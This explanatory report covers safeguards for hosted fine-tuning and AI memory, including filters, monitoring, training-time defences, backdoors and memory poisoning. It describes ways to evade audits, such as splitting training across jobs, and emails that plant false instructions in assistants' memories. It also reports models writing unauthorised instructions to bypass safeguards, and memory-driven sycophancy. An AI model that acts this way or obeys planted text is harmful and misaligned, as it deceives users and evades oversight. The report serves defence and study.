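After deploying a tuned model, the provider can still filter users' prompts and the model's answers. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple output filter would have stopped their own attacks, and complained that "developers barely seem to be even trying to defend their fine-tunable models".

By default, Microsoft blocks requests and answers that exceed its severity thresholds for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other categories, but customers can configure all of these policies. Google always blocks some personal information and sexual material involving children, but customers set the thresholds for other harms, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Adjustable filters make sense for a hospital or a crime novelist, but they offer less protection against a customer who tuned the model to cause harm, because that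 customer can also loosen the filters.

As well as using filters, companies look for suspicious behaviour over time. Google Cloud runs automatic classifiers on customers' traffic for most of its own models. If they detect something suspicious, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised staff read them. Repeated or severe abuse can lead to suspension. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, so Google knows less about how some business customers use its models.

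Google applies stricter rules to a few powerful models. It may log the prompts and answers of a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, and it analyses patterns of use. For certain models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days. The four Gemini Flash models that customers can tune are not among these models, so the stricter rules do not appear to apply to them.

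Amazon has a similar arrangement. On its European cloud, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only flagged traffic. The older AWS page described a single system for all of Bedrock. Classifiers could run on tuned models and look for recurring behaviour, but nobody read the conversations. Amazon also runs classifiers on customised Nova models, without human review, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

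It is reasonable to monitor the strongest models most closely, because they could do the most damage. But the monitoring rules depend on the name of the base model, and a tuned model may be much more likely to cause harm than its base. A risk score from the audit would be a better guide to how much monitoring a tuned model needs. The provider could store and review more of the traffic from a model that narrowly passed, and leave alone a customer whose model scored 1.

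Microsoft leaves some of the monitoring to its customers. Qiyang (2024), announcing a monitoring feature for Microsoft's OpenAI service, described a display of how much content the filters had blocked and which end users might be abusive. A furniture shop could use it to spot a user who kept asking about explosives, but it wouldn't help if the customer were the abuser.

Filters that judge each answer separately also share the main weakness of per-example screening, since a series of individually harmless answers can add up to harmful help. Providers need to connect conversations with one another and with the training job that produced the model. They would also benefit from connecting training jobs, because a customer can divide training among several jobs that each change the model only slightly. An auditor that compares each version with the previous one could pass them all, whereas a comparison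 with the original base model would show the total change. Matching new files against previously rejected ones would make it harder for an attacker to resubmit a slightly altered file from a new account. Amazon and Google describe looking for patterns in how customers use models, but those descriptions don't mention comparing training jobs across accounts.

Combining checks matters because each one covers little alone. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after training, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. If a provider screened files, audited the tuned model and then monitored its use, an attacker would have to get past all three checks, although a disguise that defeats one might also help against the others. Estimating the combined detection rate as if the checks were independent could therefore overstate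 the protection.

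## Can the training itself be made safe?

Providers can stop training on harmless data from doing much damage to a model's safeguards, usually with little loss of performance on the customer's task. The same methods are much less effective against a customer who deliberately tries to remove the safeguards.

Because providers run the training, they can add examples to the customer's file, change what the training rewards, and alter the finished adapter before anyone uses it. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up this control on release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who download a model can even switch off its external filters.

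One method, BackdoorAlign, works only if the provider controls access to the model. Li and colleagues describe how the provider mixes as few as 11 safety examples into the customer's file, each starting with the same secret random text. The model learns to connect that text with safe answers, and the provider then adds the text to every request the tuned model receives. In its developers' tests, the method restored safety to nearly its original level with almost no loss on the customer's task. Anyone who held the weights could leave the secret text out.

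### Adding safety examples to the customer's data

The simplest protection is to train on some good behaviour alongside the customer's examples. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares this with several other methods a fine-tuning service could use. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then counted misaligned replies to unrelated questions.

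Their best method chooses the added examples carefully:

1. The provider deliberately trains a few misaligned models, using flawed data from fields other than the customer's.
2. It takes a public collection of harmless questions and answers, and measures how improbable each answer is to the misaligned models and to the original model.
3. It ranks the examples by the gap between the two and keeps those at the top.
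4. It discards refusals, because too many of them made the tuned model answer ordinary questions incoherently.
5. It spreads the remaining examples evenly through the customer's data, adding about 5% to its length.

The ranking score is:

s = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε)

L is the average negative log probability per token of the answer, so a higher L means a more surprising answer. L_mis is the average L for the misaligned models, and L_orig is L for the original model. If an answer has an L of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the original, s is about 0.5. The small number ε stops answers with a very low L_orig from dominating the ranking. An answer scores high if a well-behaved model would readily give it and a misaligned one would not, so training on it pulls the model away from misalignment.

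The table compares this method with others described below. The two misalignment columns average the results for the four flawed datasets. The last two columns show how well the model learnt the harmless tasks of answering questions in Faroese and doing algebra in which the four arithmetic signs had swapped meanings.

| Training method | Misaligned replies to unrelated questions | Misaligned replies in the trained field | Faroese questions correct | Swapped-sign algebra correct |
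|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 30.0% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 40.3% | 36.1% |
| Penalty on all changes | 1.6% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Steering during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 48.8% | 34.9% |
| Instruction to misbehave during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 34.6% |

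Selected examples nearly eliminated the broad misalignment and barely affected performance on the customer's tasks. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

The method did not reduce bad answers to questions in the same field as the training data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a strength because it shows that the customer's training still works. But it's a serious limitation for a clinic that has unknowingly uploaded wrong medical advice as training data, since the model would still give that advice to patients.

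The added examples contain no refusals, so they are also the wrong remedy for a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests. The provider can instead add harmful requests paired with refusals. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeMERGE* while tuning Llama-3.1 8B on school maths. Ordinary tuning raised the model's harmful compliance rate from 11.3% to 28.3%. With the added refusals, the rate was 12.5%, and maths accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 78.2% after ordinary tuning.

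Openly harmful data is much harder to counteract. Li and colleagues mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 ordinary ones and tested Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the customer's task and training on safety examples. It reduced harmful answers from 89.0% to 78.5% in a small Llama model and from 90.0% to 77.5% in a small Qwen model. Accuracy on the task didn't suffer, but both models still answered more than three-quarters of harmful requests, so their safeguards were effectively gone. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) adds that Lisa needs large curated datasets and a lot of computation.

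### Holding the first words in place

A provider can also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The general version adds a term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λD(π, π₀)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. D measures how far the word probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of the original model, π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With an adapter, computing D needs little extra memory, because the service can switch the adapter off to get the original model's probabilities.

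This penalty discourages every change, including the ones the customer wants. In the table, it reduced broad misalignment to 1.6%, but the model learnt nothing about swapped-sign algebra. It did learn Faroese well, so the penalty seems to block tasks that contradict what the model already knows more than tasks that are merely new to it.

Since refusals depend heavily on an answer's opening, a provider could restrict the penalty mainly to the first few tokens. The 2024 study that traced refusals to those tokens tried this. Its method multiplies the usual training adjustment for each token by a weight, w:

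w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = log π₀(token) − log π(token)

When training starts, the two probabilities are equal, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. Suppose training then makes a token ten times as probable. If it is one of the second to fifth tokens, where β was 2, w falls to about 0.02 and training almost stops changing it. If it comes after the fifth token, where β was 0.1, w falls only to about 0.89 and the model keeps learning nearly as fast as usual.

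This constraint held Llama-2's rate of compliance with harmful requests to 4.6% after training on harmful examples. Against a planted backdoor, it cut harmful answers from 90.9% to 10.9% when the cue was present. It also lowered Llama-2's score on school maths from 41.7% under ordinary tuning to 37.4%, while Gemma's score was unchanged within the margin of error.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Li and colleagues report that the constraint works poorly against harmful examples, which conflicts with the 4.6% figure. They also report that an attack using only harmless data got past it. The original experiment used only 100 harmful examples, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a larger fine-tuning job.

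The constraint would also frustrate some honest customers. The furniture shop wants its model to stop refusing questions about killing woodworm, which requires changing the opening words of the model's answers, and the method suppresses that change.

### Removing the unsafe part of an adapter

The provider could instead let training run normally and then edit the adapter. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two versions of the same model: one from before its instruction and safety training, and one from after. For each layer they calculate:

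V = W_after − W_before

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

V is the change that the earlier training made to the weights, and ‖V‖ is its overall size. Multiplying the customer's update, ΔW, by C emphasises the part that lies along the same directions as V. In each layer, the service compares ΔW with CΔW and replaces ΔW with CΔW if their similarity is below a chosen threshold.

Hsu and colleagues needed to change about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama-3 to balance safety and usefulness well. The edit needs no extra data or training, and calculating C took less than a hundredth of a second on a powerful graphics chip. Providers of closed models have both versions of the weights, so they could make the edit too.

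V is a rough guide to safety, though, because the earlier training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In their own test with 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues kept the average harmfulness score at about 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. Djuhera and colleagues got weaker results even with harmless data. Maths training raised Llama-3.1's harmful compliance rate from 11.3% to 28.3%, and the method brought it back down only to 15.1%.

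A related method, SaLoRA, restricts the adapter during training to changes that should not disturb the features behind safe answers. When Li and colleagues made 5% of the training data openly harmful, SaLoRA lowered compliance with harmful requests from 96% to 84% in a Llama model and from 94% to 88% in a Qwen model. They consider it suitable for preventing accidents but far from sufficient against a deliberate attack.

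### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Steering works by a less obvious route. The provider pushes the model towards a bad trait while it trains, then stops pushing when training ends. The first step is to find the trait inside the model. Kaczér and colleagues put the same questions to a model under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful, and averaged its activations in each case:

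e = average(evil answers) − average(helpful answers)

During training, the service adds a multiple of e to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + ke

Here h is the normal activation and k sets the strength of the push. If the customer's data contains bad advice, the push already makes the model more likely to give it, so training does less to build the trait into the weights. When the provider removes the push before serving the model, most of the trait disappears too.

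Steering gave the lowest rate of broad misalignment in the comparison, 0.8%, and the model learnt both harmless tasks well. It also produced far fewer incoherent replies than adding safety examples did. But it interfered with learning from the customer's data. After training on bad legal advice, the model gave misaligned legal answers only 3.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% under ordinary tuning. Few people would mind this, though a novelist who wants the model to write a convincing villain might.

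Inoculation prompting, a related method that needs fewer resources, trains the model with a written instruction to behave badly, then removes the instruction afterwards. It worked better in a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen than in the 7-billion-weight version shown in the table.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Repair suits a provider that doesn't want to change its training software at all. Djuhera and colleagues train a second adapter on between 100 and 2,500 safety examples. The provider does this once for each base model and reuses the result for every customer. It then checks each layer of the customer's adapter with the same similarity test as Safe LoRA. Where a layer fails, the service blends the two adapters:

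ΔW_repaired = mΔW_customer + (1 − m)ΔW_safe

If m is 0.7, for example, the repaired layer combines 70% of the customer's update with 30% of the safe one. Layers that pass keep the customer's full update.

The next table shows the results after training on school maths. RESTA is an older repair method that subtracts a typical harmful change from the whole model.

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Llama-3.1 8B: maths accuracy | Qwen-2.5 7B: harmful compliance | Qwen-2.5 7B: maths accuracy |
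|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 11.3% | 73.8% | 14.2% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary tuning | 28.3% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 77.0% |
| Refusals added to the data | 12.5% | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.1% | 77.9% | 19.4% | 78.1% |
| RESTA | 11.9% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 56.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8% | 78.5% | 10.1% | 78.4% |

RESTA, a crude repair, removed almost everything Qwen had gained from the maths training, so the customer would have paid for very little. SafeMERGE left both models safer than they were before tuning, with no loss in maths. Scores on two general tests, one of knowledge and one of following instructions, barely changed.

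These are the developers' own results, on harmless customer data, with thresholds they adjusted for each model. A safe adapter might also make a model refuse harmless requests more often, so a provider should test for this before adopting the method.

Pruning is a riskier kind of repair. One method, Antidote, deletes the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes it as restoring alignment with minimal loss of usefulness. When Li and colleagues applied it to five small models containing backdoors, it clearly helped only one. In a Llama model without safety training, the rate of harmful answers to prompts that lacked the backdoor's cue rose from 4% to 88%.

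### When the customer supplies the grader or the loss

Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to make safe because the model writes its own training answers, so the provider can't simply add a few safe ones to the training file. Instead, the provider can alternate between batches scored by the customer's grader and batches of supervised safety examples.

Kaczér and colleagues tested these defences with reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5 3B on school maths. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy reached 91.3% with 5% safety examples added and 87.7% with the penalty on all changes. Weak steering left accuracy at 66.0%, about where it started, and the steering strength that had worked in supervised training cut it to 38.3%. This is likely because steering corrupts the answers the model writes during training, so the grader has few good ones to reward.

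This small experiment measured only how well the model learnt maths. A provider can use the results to judge which protections customers could tolerate, but not whether any of them prevents misalignment caused by a bad grader.

Providers mostly limit the form of graders. Google limits the range of scores and the number of rules, which does not restrict what a customer can reward, and Microsoft's gated access for GPT-5 restricts only who can use it.

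A provider could also add its own rule that deducts points for harmful answers. If the customer's total score must stay between −1 and 1, as on Google's service, a deduction of more than 2 would put every answer the rule detected as harmful below every harmless one. But the rule would not penalise harmful answers it failed to detect, and the model might learn to produce those.

Tinker lets customers write their own training procedures, which leaves the provider fewer places to intervene. The provider could insert batches of safety data between a customer's training steps, or repair each version of the model when the customer saves it. Either would spoil experiments for researchers who need to know exactly what training their model received. Repairing saved versions would also not change any text the customer had already generated from the unrepaired model.

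Providers sometimes also restrict training settings. Li and colleagues report that Google limited the learning rates and batch sizes customers could choose after researchers showed that its tuning interface leaked information useful to attackers. This made the service less flexible, even for customers with good reasons to use unusual settings.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some defences are built in before customers can fine-tune the model. The provider trains the base model so that later harmful training makes slow progress or ruins the model. This would be convenient for a fine-tuning service because, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes, the provider prepares a single hardened model, needs no access to customers' data and leaves the tuning interface unchanged.

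Many of these methods rehearse the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) describes how one of them, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who trains the model on harmful data for several steps, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked model still behaves safely. In general form, the loss is:

L = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

θ stands for the model's current weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. L_align keeps the released model safe and useful. R is large when the attacked model behaves in a way the defender doesn't want, and λ sets how much this counts. The defender may want the attacked model to go on refusing, or may want it to become useless for everything.

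The weakness is that the simulation covers only a limited attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 defences in *A Few Steps Further* and concluded that all of them rely on limiting assumptions about the attacker. They then tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with the simplest attack, which is to keep training. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples.

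The models ended up more harmful than they started in all 72 runs. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended model reached 0.528, so after three passes the defences made almost no difference.

In the one combination that held, a defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr, another open-weight model, at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended model started with an average score of 0.425 on general tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, so the provider would have had to release a much weaker product. Some other attacks succeeded but also weakened the model's abilities, which is a partial success for the defender.

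The study used one harmful dataset and ran each attack once, which is too little to rank the six defences precisely, but its main finding doesn't depend on the ranking. Another paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), found that two prominent tamper-resistance methods often fail against simpler interventions that involve no fine-tuning.

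A delay is more useful to a fine-tuning service than to the publisher of an open-weight model, because the service can limit how long a job runs. The limit would have to cover all the training a model has received, because a customer could otherwise stay under it in every job by starting each one from the last tuned model. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which studies hosted fine-tuning, also describes existing defences collapsing when training continues.

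### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals only hide what a model knows. If the model never learnt how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals would reveal much less. Developers can try to keep a model from learning this by filtering dangerous material out of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

In the main study of this approach, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text in several stages. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, whose team includes O'Brien. The filter removed many harmless documents. It substantially reduced the model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, as did another team's filter. A third team applied a version of filtering to OpenAI's gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

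The details of the filter therefore matter, and developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to do it. Results also depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not done so for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to answer harmful requests. Computer security is especially awkward to filter, because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

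Filtering is the only method here that could make a model less dangerous after its refusals have been removed, though it can't help the furniture shop keep its model's refusals. It therefore fits FAR.AI's demand that developers assume every refusal will disappear. A customer could still try to restore the filtered knowledge through fine-tuning. On a hosted service, that would mean uploading a lot of specialist text, which the provider would have a fair chance of noticing.

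Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't fix models that providers already sell. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run.

### Defences against attacks from another stage

Researchers usually test a defence against the attack it was designed for. Li and colleagues ran five experiments that tested defences against attacks from a different stage of the model lifecycle. All the attacks planted backdoors in models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

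| Defence | When it acts | Where the attacker planted the backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | After training | Training data | Clearly helped one of five models, cutting the backdoor's success from 84% to 44% |
| Safe LoRA | After training | Training data | Cut success by 8 to 26 percentage points in four of five models |
| Safe LoRA | After training | A shared adapter | Cut success by 4 points at most, leaving it at 87% or more |
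| BEAT, a detector | While people use the model | Training data | Caught at most 2% of inputs containing the cue, at a 5% false positive rate |
| Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise | Before customers arrive | The layer that turns words into numbers | The backdoor still worked 98% to 100% of the time |

Safe LoRA did best, but the backdoor often survived it. In one Llama model, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. The rates for backdoors planted in training data come from just 50 harmful prompts, so a single answer changes the rate by two percentage points.

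These defences all failed because each one protects the part of the model, or monitors for the kind of behaviour, that its designers expected an attack to involve. The methods applied before customer fine-tuning strengthened the model's middle layers, but the attacker changed a different part, so a stronger version of the same defence would not have helped.

Combining defences should therefore work better than perfecting one, but there is little evidence about which combinations are worthwhile. Li and colleagues cite one encouraging case, in which Lisa and Vaccine complemented each other because they act at different stages.

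### What a service could run today

Adding safety examples is the easiest method for a commercial service to adopt. It works with supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and Kaczér and colleagues found that it raises the cost of training roughly in proportion to the data added. Adding 5% to the furniture shop's 300 examples would mean 15 more examples and about $6 more on a $120 job. A sensible mixture would include both refusals of dangerous requests and the selected harmless examples, since the two address different failures.

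Repairing adapters is also practical, because SafeMERGE needs no retraining for each customer and can run on ordinary processors. A provider could apply it only to models that fail the safety test before release, and then test them again. The shop would then not have to work out what was wrong with its data.

The constraint on opening words would also take few resources, but it needs testing on newer models and with customers who have good reason to reduce refusals. Steering looks promising for supervised jobs but unsuitable for reinforcement fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is too unreliable to justify accepting customers the provider would otherwise turn away.

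Outsiders can't easily tell which of these methods providers already use. Anthropic said in 2024 that its tuning technique kept Claude 3 Haiku's risk low, but it didn't identify the technique. A provider could mix in safety examples or repair an adapter without visibly changing the service, so one that doesn't mention these methods may still use them. This matters to customers because a hidden safety measure could explain why a model has failed to learn part of its task.

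## Risks from memory, shared adapters, and image and voice cloning

A provider can inspect a fine-tuning job because it runs the training. With other kinds of personalisation, it has less to inspect or needs to inspect something different. Saved memories leave the weights unchanged, so a safety test of the model won't reveal a harmful memory. People often install shared adapters on their own computers, where the provider can't inspect them. A voice clone can work as its maker intended and still help them commit fraud, such as by impersonating someone to deceive that person's parents.

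| Tool | What persists | Who can alter it | Who may be harmed | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and stored instructions | Text that the service adds to later conversations | The user, the assistant, and anyone whose text the assistant reads | The user and the people they deal with | Usually the saved text and the conversations |
| Shared adapter | Weights in a downloaded file | Whoever made or re-uploaded the file | Whoever installs it, and their own users | The hosting site sees the file but not how people use it at home |
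| Cloned face or voice | An adapter or a saved voice profile | Whoever makes the clone | The person imitated and anyone the imitation deceives | A hosted service sees the samples and the output |

### How saved text shapes later sessions

By itself, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. A memory system saves text from one session and adds some of it to later ones. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this in two steps:

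M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the store of memories, and U is everything the assistant receives in a session, including the user's request and any attached document. The function W selects what to save. When the user returns with a new input U′, the function R picks memories from the enlarged store M′, and the model G writes its answer y with those memories in its context.

In some services the assistant saves memories during the conversation, while in others a separate program goes through the conversation afterwards and saves them. Some services load every memory each time, and others load only the ones closest in meaning to the request.

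An outsider can attack through U because it includes documents, emails and web pages that the user didn't write. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the statement as a preference and leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

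The saved instruction also looks more trustworthy than the original, because it came from a stranger's email but appears in the memory store as something the user asked for. A user can ignore one odd reply, but is unlikely to trace it back to a document from three weeks earlier.

If an agent follows a false instruction in its memory and then saves a record of what it did, the record may repeat the instruction. Yang and colleagues observed this copying in all five memory systems they tested, so deleting the original entry may not be enough to remove the instruction.

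### How often planted memories work

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with 700 pairs of a realistic document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or the assistant's manner. In the other 200, it concerned actions an agent should take. The table shows results for assistants that save their own memories. The last column counts only cases in which the false memory was already in the agent's context and was relevant to its task.

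| Model | Saved the false preference or belief | Saved the false instruction about actions | Acted on the false instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

These figures apply to a capable attacker, because the researchers used an automated search to improve the planted text. A cruder attack from earlier work succeeded less than 5% of the time on both GPT models, but worked in 79.0% of the preference cases with DeepSeek.

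False memories had little effect on unrelated requests. Attacks on agents succeeded at every stage, from the document to the later behaviour, in 3% to 66% of cases when the later task was related to the memory, and in at most 5% when it wasn't. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will do later, which is easy for common tasks such as sending invoices.

The software around the model also affects how often it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers gave it a memory set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. The attacks also worked on real websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose those attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

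Yang and colleagues tracked how a single planted instruction affected a series of later tasks. They built 155 task sequences and ran them with five open-source memory systems and GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. When all the tasks came from one field, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 14.5%–45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tailored the planted text to each system, this rose to 30.1%–71.0%.

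With one of these systems, Graphiti, the tailored attack affected the original session in 4.3% of runs but a later session in 30.1%. Testing only the agent's immediate reply would have missed most of the attack's effects.

Those runs began with an empty memory, which probably makes attacks easier. In a test that was harder for the attacker, the agent switched between four fields of work and started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory. The attack never affected a later task in Letta, one of the worst-hit systems in the first test. With Memora, it still affected 45.2% of runs, though only 5.3% of the individual later tasks. Long-time users of an assistant may therefore be safer than new users, but how much safer depends heavily on the product.

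### Planted and forgotten memories in everyday use

Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different attempts by 31 companies among links in 60 days of email traffic. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. The links also included an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

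All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several of the attempts concerned health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could harm users. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, so its count is good evidence that businesses see value in the technique, but not of how many users received biased advice. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the effects in its own assistant, Copilot.

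A bad memory can also come from the model itself, in which case blocking outside documents would not prevent it. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's September disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled attempts to bypass safeguards, and at least one changed what the model did next.

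The user may also forget an instruction. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and company papers, which the tool left out for months. He noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers it should have found.

### Showing, labelling, approving and deleting memories

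The simplest defence is to show users what the service has saved and let them delete it. Microsoft lets Copilot users view and remove individual memories. OpenAI's controls are less complete. OpenAI says its memory summary is a high-level view that may leave out details and sources. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reported that, after a redesign in June 2026, ChatGPT automatically combined information from many conversations, and that deleting a conversation did not delete the memories drawn from it. Users can use a temporary chat, which OpenAI says does not create or update memories, but they have to know in advance which conversations to keep out of memory.

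A memory merged from several sources is harder to check, because one sentence may draw on ten conversations and a web page. A service could help by recording where each memory came from and keeping that record when it merges or rewrites entries. It could then treat a sentence from a supplier's brochure as the supplier's claim rather than the user's wish.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related idea, marking outside text as untrusted and telling the assistant not to save memories from it. GPT-5.5 then saved 4.6% of false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 78.8%. Instructions refined by an automated search kept the rate at or below 6.2% for all six models, but it rose to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 when the attacker adapted to those instructions. A provider would therefore have to test such a defence on its own model and against attackers who know about it.

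Asking the user before saving a memory would stop many planted ones if the question showed the exact text and its source. A vague message such as "Update your preferences?" would do little good. People who see the question twenty times a day will start agreeing without reading it, so it would make sense to ask only about memories that come from outside text or that affect money, files or messages. Services that write memories after a conversation ends would have to hold new entries until the user returned.

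Expiry dates limit the damage from anything the other measures miss, including old rules like Illingworth's. In Yang and colleagues' longer sequences, planted instructions affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems, but in Letta they still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Expiry dates would work only if copies kept the original's date, since otherwise each copy would start a new expiry period.

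Providers can also scan documents before the assistant reads them, or look for signs of an attack in the model's activations. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on as few as 125 documents separated poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.95. But a detector built for one model performed close to chance on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' activations.

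Research on defences is still at an early stage. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports little work on memories planted through the outside material that agents read. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against malicious instructions in documents did not cover memory attacks, and that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit. Providers may therefore have to give up some convenience for safety.

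### Agents that send email and spend money

A false memory is more dangerous when the assistant can act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. Each has its own computer, works with the apps its user connects, and starts with information from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, the same month. It had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026).

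Meta and OpenAI both plan for their agents to make mistakes. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice-president, explains that Muse runs in an isolated part of a cloud computer and never sees the user's real passwords. A separate program controls everything Muse sends to the outside world, and Muse can't override it. Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who shows that hidden instructions can hijack one user's agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts, along with rules that users can set.

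Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that, from 2 December, Dots could sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the first sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI designed Dots to ask before a payment or booking, and users must transfer money or change passwords themselves. Hiding the password from the agent protects the password, but an agent that is already signed in doesn't need it to act on a false memory.

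Approval before payment is probably the most valuable of these controls, because it works whatever caused the mistake. It is weaker for everyday actions. For example, an email that copies an invoice to an extra address looks routine, so a program that checks only the email may let it through. The check would be more useful if it could also detect that the address came from a stranger's message.

Users have less control over a dot's memories than over its actions. According to Xcelcor, they can't view, delete or directly change an individual dot's memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing information but leaves the dot's existing memories in place. Users can follow a dot's actions in an activity log, but they can't easily find the memory that led to a particular action.

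One user discovered that Muse had agreed a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, given out his address and arranged a collection without him realising that someone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that the user might have given permission earlier. If he had, the approval system still failed, because it let him authorise something he didn't understand.

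Other problems were ordinary software flaws made worse by the agent's access. Columbus reports that malware already running on a Mac could take control of Muse without special permissions, and that Meta fixed the app within a day. In November, researchers found a chain of flaws that let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). Better memory controls would not have fixed either problem, though keeping less in memory would reduce what an intruder could steal.

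An agent's memory can store information about people who never agreed to it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points out that Muse may save details about its users' friends, relatives and contacts. Showing users what is stored doesn't help these people, because they have no account to check.

### Flattery after long use

Memory can also change a model's behaviour without any attacker. A model with access to a user's opinions may agree with the user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers with and without information drawn from two weeks of real users' conversations. Memory profiles (short summaries of a user) were associated with some of the largest increases in agreement, including 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

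The effect was not universal. Profiles did not increase agreement in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it wrote poor profiles, and information about users did not increase agreement in GPT-5.1. Flattery is therefore a common side effect of memory, but developers can probably avoid it without removing memory.

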